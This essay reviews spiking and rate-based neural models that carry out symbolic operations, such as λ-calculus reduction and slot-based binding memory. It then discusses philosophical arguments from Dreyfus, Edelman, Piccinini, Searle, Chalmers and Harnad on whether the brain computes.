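### A program that works by substitution

Lazovskiy, Kazantsev and Stasenko (2026), in *Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of λ-Calculus β-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms*, tried to build the organisation as well. Their simulated neurons run the lambda calculus, a mathematical language that Alonzo Church invented in the 1930s. Everything in it is a function. For instance, λx.x is the function that returns whatever it receives, so

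(λx.x)y → y

To take this step, called a reduction, a machine removes the λx, finds every x that belongs to it, and replaces each one with a copy of y. With a few English words added, the notation can express the rule for passive sentences. Two reductions turn (λx.λy. y was bitten by x) dog man into "man was bitten by dog". Reductions alone are enough for any computation a computer can do. Numbers are functions too, and 2 is the function that applies another function twice, λf.λx.f(f x).

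The network can't reliably reduce (λx.x)y, because no λ introduces y, and the network's code can confuse such a variable with one that a λ does introduce. It can reduce the similar expression (λx.x)(λy.y) to λy.y. It receives this expression as five tokens, one every 8 milliseconds: apply, λ, variable, λ, variable. "Apply" means that a function and its argument follow.

The network first looks for something to reduce, which means an "apply" immediately followed by a λ. A detector neuron receives the signal from "apply" after a delay of 8 milliseconds and the signal from λ after only half a millisecond. If the λ comes right after the "apply", the two signals arrive almost together and their effects add up:

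2 × 2.4 × 0.263 = 1.26

Here 2.4 is the strength of each connection and 0.263 is the voltage that one unit of strength produces. The detector fires because its threshold is 1. One signal alone would produce only 0.63. Once the detector has fired, another neuron suppresses it, so the network always reduces the leftmost pair.

Next the network has to find where the function ends. A counter neuron adds 1 for each variable and subtracts 1 for each "apply". The function's body ends when the count first reaches +1. For f(f x), the tokens are apply, f, apply, f, x, and the count goes −1, 0, −1, 0, +1.

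The network finds the variables that belong to a λ by using the λ's depth, which is the number of other λs that surround it. It stores each depth as two numbers from 0 to 7. Depth 19, for example, becomes 3 and 2 because 19 = 2 × 8 + 3. Lazovskiy and colleagues relate the first number to a position within a theta wave and the second to which wave it is. Each variable carries the two numbers of its own λ. If both match those of the λ being removed, a detector fires and marks the variable for replacement.

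This code covers depths 0 to 63. Depth 64 would get the numbers 0 and 0, the same as depth 0, so the simulated machine is finite although the lambda calculus isn't.

Finally, the network copies tokens to their new places. A pattern across 64 neurons represents each token, and each of these neurons connects to one counterpart in the destination. The source pattern fires six times while the destination neurons receive a weak background input. An active source neuron raises its counterpart's voltage by 0.78, the background adds 0.25, and the total of 1.03 makes the counterpart fire, which strengthens the connection. The counterparts of silent neurons stay at 0.25. Afterwards the source pattern can produce its copy without the background input. (The paper elsewhere gives 0.48 for the same untrained connection. The total would then be only 0.73 and copying would never start, so the two figures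 can't both be right.)

### Ten kinds of test

Lazovskiy and colleagues compared the network's answers with those of an ordinary program. The two agreed in every test.

| Test | What it covered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Sums, products and subtracting 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Logic | And, or, not, and choices in which the rejected option would run forever | 10 of 10 |
| Endless recursion | An expression that never reaches a final answer | 3 of 3 steps |
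| Repeated variables | Functions that use their variable two to six times | 7 of 7 |
| Deep nesting | Up to 25 λs | 5 of 5 |
| Unfinished parts | Expressions with reductions left under an outer λ | 4 of 4 |
| Encoding | Storing an expression and reading it back, and leaving out a simplification the network isn't meant to make | 100 of 100 stored expressions |
| Repeatability | Five identical runs of each expression | 5 of 5 |
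| Noise | Up to 10% noise in the stored depths | 5 of 5 at each level |
| Exact match | Every bit of every token after each step | 4 of 4 steps |

Adding 2 and 3 took six reductions, and subtracting 1 from 3 took eleven. The network's results also matched the program's on random expressions of up to 14 tokens. This is good evidence that the design works for small expressions, but longer ones could cause errors well before depth 64.

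The counter is the likeliest place for it, because its voltage leaks. With the published time constant of 300 milliseconds, it keeps a fraction a = e^(−8/300) ≈ 0.974 of its voltage from one token to the next. Take a function whose body applies x to itself repeatedly, x x x x x x x x. Its tokens are seven "apply"s followed by eight variables. After the seventh variable the count should be 0, but some of the earlier negative input has leaked away, and the voltage comes to

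(1 − a⁷)² / (1 − a) ≈ 1.1

That is above the threshold, so the neuron would fire one variable too early and the network would misjudge where the function ends. The tests with repeated variables went only up to six, where the same calculation gives 0.6, which is below the threshold.

### How much the designers supplied

Lazovskiy and colleagues say that they derived the connection strengths from the measured responses of their model neurons, without tuning by hand. But they chose some values to fall within narrow ranges. One neuron needs a resting input between 0.79 and 0.87 of its threshold. With less input it misses its signal, and with more it fires on its own. If the threshold were 15 millivolts above rest, this range would be just over a millivolt wide, and voltages in a living cortex commonly fluctuate by several millivolts. The noise test changed only the stored depths, not voltages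 or spike times, so it didn't test the effect of such fluctuations.

The wiring is a bigger problem. Copying relies on an exact connection from each neuron to its counterpart, which Harpaz said the cortex lacks, so the model doesn't answer his objection. The assembly calculus comes closer to answering it because it copies through random connections. The model's network also needs a separate chain of neurons for each place where a variable occurs, with one neuron for each token in the argument. If a variable occurs six times and the argument is ten tokens long, the chains need 60 neurons, with delays set for that particular expression. A brain can't grow new circuits for every sentence, so it would have to keep spare chains ready or reuse one chain, which the paper suggests as a future improvement.

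Ordinary software outside the simulated neurons also loads the expression, detects when a scan has finished, and sorts the output tokens into the right order. The paper likens the sorting to the orderly maps in sensory cortex, but gives no circuit that would do it.

The simulation's "theta cycles" are also much shorter than real theta waves, lasting 12 milliseconds rather than roughly 100 to 250. Copying one token takes six cycles, and by the paper's formula, a reduction that turns 20 tokens into 15 takes at least 1.4 seconds. With 200-millisecond cycles, the copying alone would take 18 seconds.

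Each part resembles something neuroscientists have studied. The detector resembles a model of how animals locate sounds, the counter resembles circuits that hold the eyes still, and the neurons that keep track of each token's role resemble cells in the prefrontal cortex that stay active while an animal remembers something. But these mechanisms come from different parts of the brain, and nobody has found them connected in this way. Lazovskiy and colleagues therefore seem right to call their claim "existence-theoretic, not descriptive", meaning that such a network is possible, whether or not the brain contains one.

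### Networks that learn the operation

Researchers can also train a spiking network instead of designing its circuits. With a fairly realistic learning rule, a network of 200 model neurons learned to compare ten-digit binary numbers. It received two numbers and then a sign for "equal", "less" or "greater", and had to output whether the statement was true. It was right on about 87% of examples not used in training. A network of 300 neurons learned to compute chains of ten additions, subtractions and multiplications on numbers between −1 and 1, with an average error of about 0.13.

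These networks had no built-in registers or binding mechanism. In a similar network that learned to repeat or reverse sequences, many neurons responded to mixtures of symbol, position and task, much like the cells Rigotti's team found in monkeys. So a network can learn to handle strings of symbols without developing separate parts like those of the lambda-calculus machine.

It also makes many more mistakes. If the first network's errors were independent, it would get ten comparisons in a row right only about a quarter of the time. People make mistakes in arithmetic too, so learned networks might be the better model of a person, though a worse model of a symbol system.

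*The Neuro-Symbolic Brain* (2022) represents symbols as random patterns of activity that a spiking network has learned to sustain. Each network acts as a register that holds one pattern at a time, and competition between neurons cleans up a noisy pattern. Hebbian learning can bind a pattern in one register to a pattern in another after a single exposure, and can undo the binding to free up space. Together, these parts form a toy symbolic computer, whose capacity is limited because every extra binding blurs the signal.

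### A small digital store in an analog network

van Gils, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory*, propose that the brain is mostly a graded, associative network but contains a symbolic subsystem. Their model uses firing rates, not individual spikes. Graded units represent features such as "blue" or "square", and a set of memory slots stores which features belong to the same thing.

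The slots are close to digital because each slot neuron has two stable states. If the states are 0 and 1, the neuron's activity r changes at a rate proportional to

−r(r − 0.5)(r − 1)

This is +0.024 at 0.6, so activity rises toward 1, and −0.024 at 0.4, so activity falls toward 0. Small errors therefore disappear, as they do in a logic gate. The slots also inhibit one another until only one remains active, and fast Hebbian learning ties the current features to that slot.

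Four control neurons manage the slots by signaling that an input is new, that it matches an existing memory, that it matches more than one, or that the current memory should be cleared. Suppose the model has stored a big blue square and a small blue triangle, and then receives "blue". Both memories match, so the ambiguity neuron holds back the competition between slots. When "big" arrives, the memory of the square wins the competition and the model outputs "square".

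The model scored above 95% on each of 14 tasks, which included keeping four memories apart and adding facts to an old memory. When van Gils and colleagues removed the ambiguity neuron, the model failed when two memories shared a feature but could still do the other tasks. Without the novelty neuron, it could store nothing. Removing the neuron for existing memories made no difference. These results show which parts this model relies on, but a brain could divide the work differently.

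Van Gils and colleagues compare the competing slots to the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where few cells are active at once and inhibition is strong. They compare a second set of slots, which can keep several memories active together, to CA3, a neighbouring area whose cells excite one another. They expect the whole subsystem to extend into the prefrontal cortex and elsewhere. These comparisons are reasonable but rest on general similarities. The team also set the parameters by hand and thinks they may be fitted too closely to the kinds of sequence in the tests.

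The model is also far from a full symbol system. It can't choose a slot by its address or go through the slots one by one. Its artificial language has no subjects or objects, so the model can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It also can't yet put one structure inside another.

### From a working model to a brain

Together these models refute the claim that neuron-like units cannot compute with symbols. They don't show that a brain contains such circuits, that the circuits could develop there, or that they would work despite the brain's noise. The learned networks come closest to addressing how the circuits could develop, and Maass's pools come closest to addressing noise, but neither can substitute one structure for another as generally as the lambda-calculus machine can.

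A working model is also only weak evidence that brains do use symbols. Its main value is that it is specific enough to be wrong. Several predictions follow from these designs, and recordings could test them:

- If the brain marks bindings by phase, neurons for a word should fire at a point in the theta rhythm that depends on how deeply the word is nested in the sentence. The same word at the same depth should have the same phase in different sentences.
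- If the brain counts its way to the end of a phrase, some neurons should change their activity step by step as a phrase opens and closes, and others should fire when it is complete. Nonsense sentences with the same grammar should produce the same pattern.
- If the brain substitutes by copying tokens, understanding "it" should take longer when "it" stands for a long phrase, and the phrase's pattern should reappear piece by piece. If the brain only activates a link to a stored memory, length should matter much less.
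- If the hippocampus works like the bundle model, hearing "the blue one" with two blue things in memory should activate both memories in CA3. The competing memories in the dentate gyrus should stay quiet until another word settles the matter.
- A signal for ambiguity should appear before the brain picks a memory. Disrupting it should cause mix-ups between similar memories and leave distinct ones alone.

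The third prediction is probably the most useful, because it separates two kinds of symbol system. The first two would be harder to interpret, since nested sentences might cause similar changes just by being more demanding.

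## From the neural evidence to the case against computationalism

The simulations show that neuron-like units can run symbolic programs. But real brains have firing rates that vary by degrees, patterns that drift, and wiring that differs from one individual to the next. Some critics conclude that the brain doesn't work with symbols, and others that it doesn't compute at all. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because computationalism, the view that thinking is computation of some kind, could be true of a brain that contained no symbols.

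### When a mismatch refutes a theory

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, used the word "anomaly" for an observation that violates the expectations of an established theory. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists always live with some anomalies and are often right to. For example, the point where the moon comes closest to the earth moves all the way around the moon's orbit about once every nine years, but Newton's calculation gave only half that speed. The discrepancy lasted about sixty years, and a few people proposed changing the law of gravity. Around 1750, Alexis Clairaut showed that the law did not need changing and that earlier mathematicians had oversimplified the calculation.

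An anomaly alone doesn't refute a theory because a theory rarely predicts anything by itself:

1. If the theory and some further assumptions are true, we should observe a certain result.
2. We don't observe it.
3. Either the theory is false or at least one of the further assumptions is.

A symbolic theorist might have assumed that single spikes are digits, or that a symbol always uses the same neurons. Graded firing rates and changes over time in which neurons respond to an odour count against those assumptions. The theorist can legitimately drop them and keep the theory, but the theory predicts less about the brain with each assumption dropped.

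Kuhn thought scientists give up a theory when serious anomalies persist and a rival is available. Chemists had long known that metals gain weight when roasted, which was hard to explain under the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Most abandoned phlogiston only after Antoine Lavoisier proposed a rival theory based on oxygen.

### Dreyfus and the biological assumption

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus brought Kuhn into the debate about symbols in 1972. Newell and Simon had compared a program's steps with what a person reported while solving a problem, and said that the program explained the person's behaviour with five exceptions. Dreyfus objected that physicists could tolerate the moon's departures from Newton's theory because the theory already worked extremely well elsewhere, while Newell and Simon had no such record. They could treat the exceptions as minor only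 if they had independent grounds for believing that people think in discrete steps, and evidence from the brain might have provided those grounds.

Dreyfus called the idea that it did so the biological assumption. It holds that the brain processes information in discrete operations, using something like on-off switches. He argued against it roughly as follows:

1. The brain would be a digital computer only if each pulse corresponded to a step in processing information.
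2. The smallest unit with such a role seems to be the rate of pulses, and neurons combine their inputs by degrees before they fire at all.
3. The brain therefore seems to work as an analog device.
4. Facts about the brain give no reason to expect a digital program to reproduce human intelligence.

The evidence in the second step has held up well, but the first step is too strict. A machine could use a burst of about 50 pulses as a single digit, and losing one pulse wouldn't matter as long as the rest of the machine responded the same way.

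Dreyfus didn't think this argument settled how the mind works. Neurophysiologists could find out whether the brain was a digital computer, but psychologists describe the mind at another level, so he criticised their theories separately. He pointed out that a computer can calculate the equilibrium of a chemical solution in small steps, but the solution doesn't go through those steps to reach it. Likewise, a program that predicts what a person will do may work differently from the person. He also noted that a digital brain wouldn't have proved Newell and Simon right, because it might be a randomly connected network that didn't follow the kind of program they had in mind.

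*Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, cites Daniel Crevier's observation that few people still held the biological assumption in the early 1970s and that nobody argued with Dreyfus about it. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2002) argues that the rest of Dreyfus's critique mostly concerns programs that compute over explicit representations and does not apply to other kinds of computation.

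### Edelman and the variable brain

Gerald Edelman won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies before he turned to the brain. The immune system makes a great variety of antibodies and multiplies those that fit an invader. Edelman thought the brain works similarly, producing varied connections and strengthening the ones that prove useful. Hachette Book Group's summary of his 1992 book *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* describes his view that the brain is more like the ecology of a jungle than a computer.

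His argument, which Chalmers quotes in part from an earlier book, goes like this:

1. A computer needs exactly specified circuits, and input that arrives as unambiguous symbols, like the marks on a Turing machine's tape.
2. Brains vary enormously from one individual to another, at many levels of organisation.
3. The world doesn't come divided into symbols. Animals have to sort it into categories themselves.
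4. The brain is therefore not a computer.

In the interview *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman adds that a logical system often treats variation as noise, whereas a system based on selection needs variation to select from.

The variation is real, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Two processors from different manufacturers can have very different circuits and still run the same program. Two artificial neural networks that start with different random connections can learn to give the same answers and still end up with different connections. Computers can also carry out selection. A program can generate random solutions to a problem, keep the best ones and vary those again.

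The argument works better against the claim that the brain is built from an exact blueprint, which a symbolic theorist need not accept. Chalmers replies that computationalists never claimed that the brain has a moving head like a Turing machine's, or that the environment is its tape. A computational description of the brain might have to go down to individual neurons, and might differ from person to person. Edelman's point about categories is harder to answer, because a symbolic theory has to explain how "dog" comes to stand for dogs.

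### Piccinini's argument by elimination

Piccinini makes the most detailed case from neuroscience. He considers the ways in which a brain could process language-like thoughts and eliminates those that need missing hardware:

1. Some human thinking uses representations with a language-like structure.
2. Computation is the only known physical process that can handle such structures in accordance with their meaning.
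3. The computation is either digital, as classical theories hold, or nondigital.
4. A digital version needs a digital code. To explain much about thinking, it also needs memory separate from its processors, and controls that keep track of what is stored where.
5. Brains have none of these.
6. Brains therefore process language-like representations by nondigital computation.

The first premise rests on grammar as well as on speech and inner speech. Some thoughts involve distinctions, such as those between "I" and "you" or "was" and "is", that have no known counterpart outside language. Piccinini supports the fifth premise with several kinds of evidence, which bear on different versions of the classical theory.

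| Evidence about brains | Versions it counts against |
|---|---|
| The important properties of spikes vary by degrees | All |
| Location carries information, but neighbouring groups of neurons blend together, unlike the digits in 86 | All |
| Neurons add up thousands of inputs over continuous time | All |
| One area takes part in many functions, and several areas can perform the same one | Those with specialised processors |
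| The same connections store information and process it | Those with separate memory |
| Those connections also change while they are in use | Those that keep learning apart from processing |

The evidence in the top half of the table is stronger. Piccinini acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how specialised brain areas are. Computers also share parts between functions, as when the same adding circuit serves a game and a spreadsheet. The evidence about learning depends on the level of description. An artificial neural network on a laptop can store, process and learn with the same connections, although the laptop keeps its memory apart from its processor.

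Elimination also works only if the list includes every good candidate. Piccinini describes a spectrum between classical and nonclassical systems, with a grey area of networks that are digital in some respects but not others. He sets that area aside because the existing models in it are based more on engineering and mathematics than on evidence about brains. But a mostly graded brain with a small digital store, like the one van Gils and colleagues simulated, would belong there. The case against a fully classical brain is therefore much stronger than the case against a brain with some classical parts.

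### Which theories does the evidence reach?

The neural evidence could count against three different claims: that all thinking is symbolic computation, that the brain is a digital computer of some kind, or that the brain computes at all. Most of it is relevant only to the first two.

| Finding | Against a purely symbolic account | Against a digital brain | Against any computation |
|---|---|---|---|
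| Graded firing rates and timing | Strong | Strong for signals between neurons, weaker for large groups | None |
| Wiring that varies between brains | Weak | Weak | None |
| Patterns that drift or depend on context | Moderate | Weak | None |
| No known addressable memory | Strong if the theory needs one | Weak, since a digital machine can do without | None |

The last column is empty because analog computers also work with graded quantities, and neural networks compute with learned connections and without a separate memory. To show that a brain doesn't compute, a critic would need to define computation and then show that the brain's activity doesn't meet the definition.

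Piccinini and Maley both say the brain computes, but not digitally. Piccinini's main reason for saying it computes is that the rules neurons follow depend on the rate and timing of spikes, not on the particular chemicals involved, so other materials could in principle follow the same rules. Maley argues that the mathematical theory of computation can't determine which physical objects compute, just as number theory can't determine how many clouds are in a photograph, because someone first has to decide what counts as one cloud. By his criteria, the claim that the brain computes could turn out to be false, for instance if the brain had no representations.

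In *The Cognitive Basis of Computation*, Hutto, Myin and colleagues say they think this concedes too much to computation. They argue that the evidence that led Piccinini and Bahar to propose a third kind of computation would, taken alone, equally justify concluding that brains don't compute. They are right about that, so Piccinini and Bahar also need their premise that the brain manipulates signals for the information they carry, whatever the signals are made of.

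Hutto and colleagues also raise a weaker objection to that premise, saying they can't see how a physical process could manipulate something defined in abstract terms. A drum and a flashing light can have the same rhythm, yet a dancer can follow the drum without responding to anything abstract. Similarly, a neuron can respond to a physical spike rate even though something other than a neuron could have the same rate.

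The 2025 book *The Idealized Mind* challenges computationalism on different grounds. *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley* argues that computational models of the brain give no evidence that nervous systems compute. *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan* describes such models as idealised and says the book also criticises Piccinini's account of computation. A good computer model of a storm doesn't show that the storm computes, so the argument removes some of the support that Piccinini draws from the success of computational neuroscience. It weakens Maley's case less, because he argues from particular mechanisms, such as the one that helps a moth escape from bats.

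### Could neurons implement a symbolic level?

The strongest defence of symbols is compatible with nearly everything the critics say about neurons. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a theory of thinking describes representations and the steps that transform them, while neurons may only implement those steps. A computer can run a word processor even though its transistors contain no paragraphs. Similarly, a network of graded units could be the hardware for a symbolic mind.

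Piccinini replies that this leaves out a level. The architecture, meaning the processors, the memory and how they fit together, lies between the steps of a procedure and the physical material. Engineers can build one architecture out of vacuum tubes, relays or microchips. But a machine without anything that works as a logic gate can't run a digital program, whatever its material. A general-purpose analog computer likewise needs parts that integrate, whether a ball turning on a disc or an electronic amplifier. The brain's organisation therefore limits which procedures it could follow, so neuroscience is relevant to more than the implementation.

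Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's essay gave a better version of the defence. A computer can imitate a different computer, called a virtual machine, as when a laptop runs games written for an old console. Perhaps large groups of neurons are organised so that their joint activity passes through the states of a symbolic machine, even though each neuron is noisy and graded.

Piccinini answers that a virtual machine consists of data and instructions in the memory of a digital computer. The host computer needs digital storage, addresses and a way to keep track of each step. The defence therefore assumes that the brain has this hardware, which is the point in dispute.

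That is true of virtual machines in the programmer's sense, but the readers' proposal doesn't require a virtual machine. A logic gate has discrete states even though its voltage varies continuously, and it doesn't need a computer to run on. The simulated network that Lazovskiy and colleagues built takes symbolic steps because of its wiring, not because it stores a description of a symbolic machine.

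Piccinini counts large language models as nonclassical because they represent language with continuous values, yet they run on digital chips. If that is right, the format of the hardware alone doesn't determine the format of the system it supports. The comparison with brains is imperfect, because digital computers are built to imitate almost anything and brains may not be.

Piccinini has a better answer, which is that even this looser kind of symbolic level would need precise timing and control, and he finds no sign of these in brains. The defence therefore shows only that a symbolic level is possible. The monkeys' action symbols are a small step towards showing that the brain has one.

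### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

If the brain did have a symbolic level, neuroscientists might not be able to recognise it. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested some of neuroscience's methods on a machine whose design is fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time, as if studying brain damage. They also analysed the transistors' switching as if it were neural spikes, and looked for parts whose activity predicted that of others.

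Disabling certain transistors stopped only one of the games. Such a transistor does a basic job that the game depends on, such as helping to add two numbers, so it would be a mistake to call it the Donkey Kong transistor. Piccinini reports that the methods failed to recover the chip's hierarchical and modular design.

This matters because much of the case against a symbolic level consists of things nobody has found. Suppose you think there is an even chance that the brain has such a level. If your methods would detect it 90% of the time, an unsuccessful search should lower your estimate to

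(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the same search should lower it only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

The chip study suggests that the lower detection rate is more realistic for some parts of a computer. It doesn't support the existence of a symbolic level, though, because a search would also fail if there were nothing to find. It also doesn't weaken the evidence that graded spike rates affect what neurons do, but defenders of a symbolic level already accept that evidence. The two sides disagree about clocks, addresses and controls, where the evidence is mostly that researchers haven't found them.

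When Jonas and Kording reduced the chip's activity to a few patterns, some of these did follow its clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. If the brain had a clock as regular and widespread as a computer's, similar methods would probably have revealed it by now, but they could much more easily miss a system of addresses.

Piccinini points out that finer methods can succeed. In 2010, Greg James and colleagues reverse-engineered the same chip transistor by transistor, using methods Piccinini compares to modern brain mapping. But a wiring map doesn't explain the design by itself, since Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring from that team's work when they built their simulation, and their analyses still failed. James's team also knew exactly what a transistor does, whereas neuroscientists are still discovering what dendrites can do.

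Piccinini adds that anyone who believes in a hidden symbolic level should provide evidence for it. That is a fair demand, and the current lack of evidence is a good reason not to believe in one. But that lack better supports the claim that nobody has found a classical architecture than his conclusion that the evidence rules one out.

### Searle's wall

Some arguments against computational theories don't depend on neural evidence. The best known come from the philosopher John Searle. His paper *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) separates its title question from two others, whether a computer can simulate the brain and whether the mind is a program. Searle says a computer can simulate the brain, just as it can simulate the weather, but he denies that the mind is a program. He bases this denial on his Chinese room argument from 1980. A person who knew no Chinese could answer questions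 in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, so following a program isn't enough for understanding.

His new argument concerns whether the brain is a digital computer:

1. To be a digital computer is to have states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and that change according to a program.
2. Physics alone doesn't make anything a 0 or a 1. An observer has to assign these roles.
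3. Nobody could therefore discover that the brain is a digital computer, because being one isn't a physical fact about it.

Hutto and colleagues illustrate the second premise with an example borrowed from Mark Sprevak. A circuit has two inputs and outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. The circuit computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 5 volts means "false".

Searle thought the standard definition would make the wall behind him a computer, because with so many molecules moving in it, some pattern of their movements must match the structure of the word processor WordStar. He accepted that a stricter definition could exclude the wall, but thought computation would still depend on an observer. If he is right, neural evidence is irrelevant, because even a brain full of perfect digits would be a computer only relative to an observer.

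Chalmers offers a stricter definition. A physical system implements a computation if its parts correspond to the parts of the computation and its states reliably cause one another in the corresponding way. This must hold for every state the system could be in, including those that never occur. Take a tiny machine with three parts that can each be on or off. It has eight possible states, and each must lead to the right one of the eight. If the next states were random, the chance of getting them all right would be

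(1/8)⁸ ≈ 1 in 17 million

Chalmers's example has 1,000 parts with ten possible values each, which makes the chance of an accidental match extremely small. Searle's wall may contain a pattern that matches one run of WordStar, but the wall wouldn't have responded correctly if someone had pressed a different key.

This deals with the wall example, but the circuit can still be described as computing either "and" or "or". Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several computations at once. The pattern of causes is the same under both descriptions and doesn't depend on an observer. That pattern may be all that a theory of how the brain works requires, but it doesn't determine what the signals mean.

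### Harnad and the meaning of symbols

Harnad (1994), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, argues that meaning is where computation falls short. He agrees with Chalmers that walls aren't computers in any interesting sense. In a serious symbol system, the interpretations must fit together throughout. If you swapped the meanings of "if" and "not", the rest of English would stop making sense. But he thinks a consistent interpretation still isn't enough for thought:

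1. Computation manipulates symbols by their shapes, which have no connection to what the symbols mean.
2. The symbols therefore have meaning only for someone who interprets them.
3. A person's thoughts are about things without anyone interpreting them.
4. Thinking is therefore more than computation.

Harnad compares a pure symbol system to a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a word, then look up the words in its definition, without ever reaching a meaning. He calls this the symbol grounding problem. He proposes connecting symbols to the world through the senses and movement, as in a robot that uses "cat" when it encounters a cat. He argues that turning light into a signal isn't computation, just as a simulated furnace doesn't heat a house.

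This counts against the view that thinking is only symbol manipulation. It doesn't show that brains lack symbols, and Harnad's own proposal includes them. A computationalist could accept the whole argument and say that a mind consists of computation connected to a body and a world. A claim that the brain computes needn't include a complete theory of meaning.

Piccinini thinks nonclassical brains have an advantage in grounding because they build their representations while interacting with the world. They may well do so, but a digital robot that learned from its cameras could do the same. Grounding therefore distinguishes systems with senses from systems without them more clearly than it distinguishes graded brains from symbolic ones.

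### Does a mind need the right computation or the right material?

Chalmers separates the claim that the brain manipulates symbols from two more general claims, that computation can explain thinking and that the right computation is enough to produce a mind. He suspects that the first claim is false but accepts the other two.

Chalmers's reason is that most mental properties depend on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. He believes a brain would still think if each neuron were replaced with a chip that responded to its inputs in the same way. Digestion is different because it requires particular chemicals, so a stomach rebuilt from metal parts that interacted in the same pattern would not break down food.

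Such a system might contain no symbols in Fodor's sense. The basic units of its computation would be neuron-like parts, and only patterns across many of them would have meaning. Chalmers also doesn't think that graded signals are an obstacle, since a digital simulation can approximate a continuous process as closely as required, and the brain's noise would obscure any finer details.

Consciousness is harder, because it isn't obvious that having an experience amounts to playing a causal role. Chalmers argues for the same conclusion with a thought experiment:

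1. Suppose a silicon copy of a brain has the same organisation but different experiences.
2. If we turn the brain into the copy by small replacements, two of the stages along the way will differ in under a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences.
3. We could install both versions of the differing part in one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might change the person's experience from red to blue.
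4. The organisation would stay the same, so the person would behave and report exactly as before and couldn't notice the change.
5. It is absurd that an experience could change so much without the person being able to notice. The silicon copy must therefore have the same experiences.

The argument depends on whether such an unnoticed change is absurd. Someone who thinks experience depends on biology could accept it as strange but possible. Chalmers also assumes a chip could play a neuron's whole role. Hutto and colleagues doubt that thinking depends so little on what it is made of, and quote Daniel Dennett's remark that detecting light takes something photosensitive. That restricts the materials for an eye, but it doesn't show that only living cells would work.

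They also object that Chalmers's definition of computation is too broad to explain much. Under it, colliding balls on a pool table would count as adding vectors, but we learn nothing new about pool by calling this computation. Chalmers can reply that computing might be what makes something a mind, even though it isn't what makes something a pool table, but he still has to say which computations produce minds.

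The neural evidence could help show what a computer would have to reproduce to have a mind. If thinking is purely symbolic, a program that reproduced only the symbols and rules might be enough. If it isn't, such a program would leave out some of the causes of thought, and a computer might have to reproduce the interactions of individual neurons.
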